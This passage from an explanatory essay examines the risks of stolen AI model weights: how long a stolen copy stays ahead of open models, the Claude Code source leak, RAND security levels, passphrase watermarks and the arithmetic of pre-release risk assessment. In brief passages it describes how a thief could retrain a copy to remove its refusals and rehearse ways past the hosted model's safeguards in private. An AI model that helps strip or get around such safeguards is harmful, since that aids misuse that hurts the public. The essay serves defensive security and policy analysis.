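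In this illustration, the open models start five months behind, which is within the range of CAISI's comparisons in the summer of 2026. Better scaffolds for the stolen copy extend its lead by two and a half months. Once the open models catch up, other people can download a model as capable as the thief's. Banerjee gives this as a reason to doubt that stolen weights are worth much.

But the copy can do harm even after other models overtake it. It still completes 35% of the tasks, and more as scaffolds improve. The theft, however, no longer adds to the danger. In hacking, the danger itself may also fall as defenders use newer models to find and repair the flaws the old one could exploit, but biology has no equally quick repair.

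A thief could get a longer lead by stealing a model before its release. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the general public, and a copy stolen during that period would have been further ahead of any downloadable model than one stolen after release. Banerjee thinks such a theft would be most valuable if the model could speed up the thief's own AI research. A country that used a stolen model to build a better one would no longer depend on the ageing copy.

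### Training without a supervisor

Someone with an ordinary account can also build scaffolds. The weights add full control over training, which a thief could use to remove the model's refusals and to make it better at a harmful task.

Extra training doesn't always add much ability, though. Lbath and colleagues compared it with scaffolding, using the same pool of practice tasks. Reinforcement learning raised Gemma-4-31B from 45.5% to 57.5% on the main benchmark, while a new scaffold raised it to about 78%. Training needed more than seven times as many practice attempts to match the scaffold, and it produced no significant gain on the smaller Gemma model. In this experiment, then, access to the weights added less ability than a method any customer could use. However, the models were small, and the researchers used a low-compute form of training that adjusts only a small set of added weights.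 A thief could also combine training with scaffolding.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions that weights can also be used to look for weaknesses in similar closed models. A stolen copy would resemble the hosted model more closely than any open model does. The thief could practise getting past its refusals in private, then sell the technique to people who use the hosted service. The copy alone wouldn't help the thief practise against the classifiers, which would be a reason to steal those too.

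### The Claude Code leak

On March 31, 2026, the public got the original source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding scaffold, but not the weights of any Claude model. Anthropic had accidentally included the code in a release. *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (Nolan, 2026) put the leak at around 500,000 lines in roughly 1,900 files. Anthropic blamed human error in packaging the release and said it wasn't a security breach. An early version of Claude Code had leaked in a similar way in February 2025.

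Security researcher Chaofan Shou found the code and posted about it on X. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026), people had copied the whole codebase to several GitHub repositories within hours, and these quickly gathered tens of thousands of stars and forks. Anthropic could correct its next release, but it had no more control over those copies than it would have over stolen weights.

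Gundlach and colleagues cite the leak to argue that protecting scaffolds may be just as important as protecting models. If a company has fitted a model and a scaffold closely to each other, a thief needs both to get the full performance, so stealing only one does less damage. But if the scaffold works well with any model, a leak could improve many models. They suggest that a company could make a stolen scaffold less useful by having it depend on tools that only the company can access.

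The leak would probably have been of little help to someone who already had Claude's weights. Claude Code runs on customers' computers, so a thief could have obtained the finished program anyway. Readable source code makes it easier to remove restrictions and connect the program to a stolen model, but Liu and Han found that Opus 5.5 programmed almost as well with free scaffolds as with Claude Code. However, Gundlach and colleagues found that Claude models performed exceptionally well with Claude Code on CORE-Bench Hard, which tests the ability to reproduce scientific papers, so the benefit could be larger in some kinds of work.

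The greater risk may have been to the hosted models. Roy Paz, a researcher at the security company LayerX, told Nolan that the code could reveal how Anthropic's internal systems work and help skilled attackers look for ways around the safeguards.

The comparison with weights seems overstated for most scaffolds. Lbath and colleagues' method can fit a new scaffold to a model for tens of dollars plus the cost of the trial runs, while a leading model costs hundreds of millions to develop. A company may have private scaffolds that are much harder to replace, for instance because they contain specially trained models, and those deserve stronger protection. RAND's 2026 framework allows different levels of protection, as in its example of a company that guards its weights at the fourth of five security levels and its know-how at the second.

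### What this means for guarding the weights

In the worked example, the developer should protect the weights as if the model completed 38% of the tasks, although its tests show only 30%. The developer also needs that protection as soon as the weights exist, because delaying a public release does nothing to stop a thief.

Companies may not have reached that standard. RAND's first security level protects against amateurs, the third against criminal groups and dishonest employees, and the fifth against a state that has made the company a priority target. In *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker guessed that most leading companies were finishing the second level and moving to the third. No company had published its level, so this is one expert's impression, and companies may have improved since.

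RAND notes that guarding copies of a model has no value once its weights are public. By similar reasoning, a developer could relax its protection of an old model once open-weight models can do everything dangerous that the old one can. Until then, the old weights need guarding even if the developer no longer sells access to them.

A developer can prepare for a successful theft by training its model to respond in a special way to a secret passphrase, as Banerjee describes. If a suspicious model later appeared online, the developer could enter the phrase to check whether it was a stolen copy. Unlike a classifier, this feature is in the weights, so the thief would take it too. But it can only identify the copy, and only if the thief lets other people use it. Further training might also remove it.

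### What this means for assessments before release

A risk assessment that covers only the hosted model can miss most of the remaining danger. Suppose people make *N* harmful attempts on the hosted model, a thief would make *M* attempts with a stolen copy, and the chance of theft is *q*. With the success rates from the worked example, the expected number of successes is

0.0038 × *N* on the hosted model and *q* × 0.38 × *M* on the stolen copy.

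Theft and hosted misuse add equal expected harm when *q* = 0.01 × *N*/*M*. If the thief would make as many attempts as all the hosted model's misusers together, the two are equal at a 1% chance of theft. If the misusers make 20 times as many attempts as the thief, the chance of theft would have to be 20%. Before the classifier was added, with equal numbers of attempts, the two would have been equal only if theft were certain. A better classifier reduces the total risk but makes theft a larger share of what is left.

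The chance of theft and the number of attempts a thief would make are the most important inputs here and the hardest to estimate. Counting successes also weights all attackers equally, although a state with a stolen model might choose far more damaging targets than a typical misuser.

An assessment can still avoid the most obvious error, relying on the same safeguards for a hosted model and a stolen copy. Monitoring, account bans and the promise to tighten safeguards later are good reasons to accept some risk from a hosted model, but the developer should disregard them when assessing theft. It should instead test a retrained version of the model, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and then allow for better scaffolds over the years in which the copy might be useful. If the result is unacceptable, a stricter classifier won't help, and the developer would have to make theft very unlikely or keep the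 dangerous ability out of the weights.
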